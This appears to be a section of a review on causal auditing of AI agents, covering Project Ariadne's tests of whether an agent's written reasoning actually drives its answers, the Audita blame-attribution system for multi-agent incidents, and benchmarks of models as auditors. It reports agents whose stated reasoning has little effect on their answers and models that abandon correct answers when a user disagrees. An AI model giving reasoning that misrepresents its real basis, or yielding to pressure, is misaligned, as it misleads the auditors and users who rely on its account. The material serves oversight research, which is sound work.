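Agents often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor readable steps to change. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) treats each step as a variable in a causal model. Khanzadeh tested an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by reversing the logic of its first reasoning step and having it continue from there. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged how similar the new answer was to the original. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the answer stays nearly the same despite a substantial change to the reasoning.

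| Type of question | Violations | Average similarity of answers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92% | 0.938 |
| Science | 96% | 0.970 |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.671 |

In one case the agent had to start from the claim that humans do not cause climate change, and it still reached almost exactly its original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the written reasoning has little effect on the answer, which comes from what the model learned in training.

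The experiment supports a weaker claim. Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original conclusion. In those cases the written reasoning may well have determined the answer, since the correction is part of it. To test that, the auditor would have to remove the correction as well. The original answer may also have had more than one sufficient reason. If the lender's agent gave short tenure as its reason for refusing the applicant, reversing that step might leave the refusal in place because her income was low, even if tenure did count.

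The agent also resamples its later steps after an edit, so the audit does not hold the noise fixed. Some of the changed answers in mathematics could come from this resampling, and Khanzadeh does not report how often answers change when the agent is rerun without an edit. The size of the study is also unclear. The description of the experiment mentions 500 questions, but the discussion reports 30 reasoning traces with an overall violation rate of 76.7%, which matches 23 out of 30. The three rates in the table, however, require at least 40 traces.

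### Audita and incidents with several agents

When several agents work together, an auditor may want to know which of them caused an accident. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe a system that answers this from a signed record. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages that it acted on, and the system seals the record in a Merkle tree, as Causal Evidentiary Governance does for loan decisions. After an accident, Audita works in three stages:

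1. It discards commands whose effects never reached the accident, such as an order that a safety lock blocked.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of messages without which the accident would not have happened, and grades each one.
3. It reruns the events without the suspected cause and reports that cause only if the risk of the accident falls.

The grade for a message is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

where X is the set of messages that have to change together and W is a set that the calculation holds at their actual values. For example, if two agents each order a machine to start and either order is enough, removing one of them changes nothing. The auditor has to remove both, so X has two members and each agent gets a grade of 1/2. A missing message, such as an order to stop that a supervisor never sent, can also count as a cause.

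Audita reports an agent as culpable only if the agent was a cause and broke a duty registered in advance. Du and Chen tested this on a team of language models that solved school mathematics problems. The team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen introduced faults and compared each method's grades with the true grades.

| Method | Total error in the grades |
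|---|---|
| Language model reading the log | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over different combinations of agents | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without access to them | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, which a method that names only one cause can't represent. But the true grades use the same definition of responsibility and the same duties as Audita, so the test favours it. Without the duties, its error rises to 0.408, no better than removing one message at a time. Du and Chen also found that changing the registered duties, while leaving the causal facts alone, reversed the culpability finding in 69.8% of cases. As with admissible paths, whoever writes the duties strongly influences the verdict. With the smallest of three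 language models, Shapley values were more accurate than Audita, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

In simulated factory accidents with no culprit, Audita blamed nobody in 300 cases, while language models that read the log always named someone, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. But on an existing set of 184 logs that nobody can rerun, Audita identified the right agent in only 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models.

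The comparison shows how much Audita depends on replay. An exact replay requires fixed model weights and a setup that always gives the same output for the same input, so Du and Chen switched sampling off and ran the replays one at a time. If the model runs on a company's servers, the auditor may have to repeat the replay and estimate how much the risk changes. Audita also assumes that nobody steals a signing key and that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not shift it onto anyone else. The factory tests are all simulations. The amount of computation doubles with each extra candidate cause, so Audita can give an exact answer within a second for only about eight candidates.

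### Whether a language model can carry out the audit

A language model might also do the auditor's work by reading a file, proposing a causal graph and calculating what would have happened. The last step requires following a change through everything that depends on it, and *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur et al., 2026) tests a similar ability. The model receives a history of actions in a simulated environment, such as a database or a game, and must predict what the environment will return after one more action. The benchmark has 1,632 tasks, with correct answers obtained by running the action. The best of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 49.57% of them.

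Average success was 43.49% when the action changed nothing and 5.10% when it also changed things not named in it. The low figure mostly reflects long histories with hidden values to keep track of, because almost all the tasks in the second category are long synthetic exercises that the researchers assigned to it by design. In the 24 tasks where they measured the spread of the effects, average success was 51.88%. The low figure is therefore not direct evidence about audits, where changing an applicant's group also has to change her tenure and pay. In one of the long tasks, Astra correctly inferred that a hidden value was 89, while xAI's Grok 4.6 inferred 262 and then applied every formula correctly to the wrong number. An audit can fail in the same way if the abduction step gets the noise wrong.

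The loan model has three short equations, so these results are weak evidence of whether a current language model could handle it. An auditor doesn't need to find out, because ordinary code can run the equations without such errors. A language model is more useful for tasks that code can't do, such as proposing which causes to include or judging whether the evidence supports a claim.

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tests that kind of judgement with 5,147 short cases, each containing a causal claim. For counterfactual claims, the model has to label the claim valid, invalid, or conditional on information the case does not give. One case concerns whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. The right answer is conditional, because the coaches, teammates and injuries would have been different.

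Five models answered between 31.0% and 71.5% of 200 counterfactual cases correctly. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, while the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 59.5% and too often called a claim conditional. The older model's lead may partly reflect how the cases were developed, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped check them. All five models predate the current generation, so these percentages are a poor guide to what today's models can do.

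Two other findings identify weaknesses to test for in any model that acts as an auditor. Some models abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. A lender that disputes an unfavourable audit would apply the same kind of pressure. In a separate test on 1,000 cases, five models identified the flaw in a causal claim 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they identified the flaw and then gave a final answer that didn't take it into account.

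A language model could therefore report a likely hidden confounder in the loan graph and still clear the lender's decision. The auditor can prevent this by using a fixed rule for the final verdict instead of the model's judgment, as CIVeX does for executing actions. The language model would list possible confounders, code would calculate how strong each would have to be to reverse the result, and the gate would refer the case if an expert found that strength plausible.
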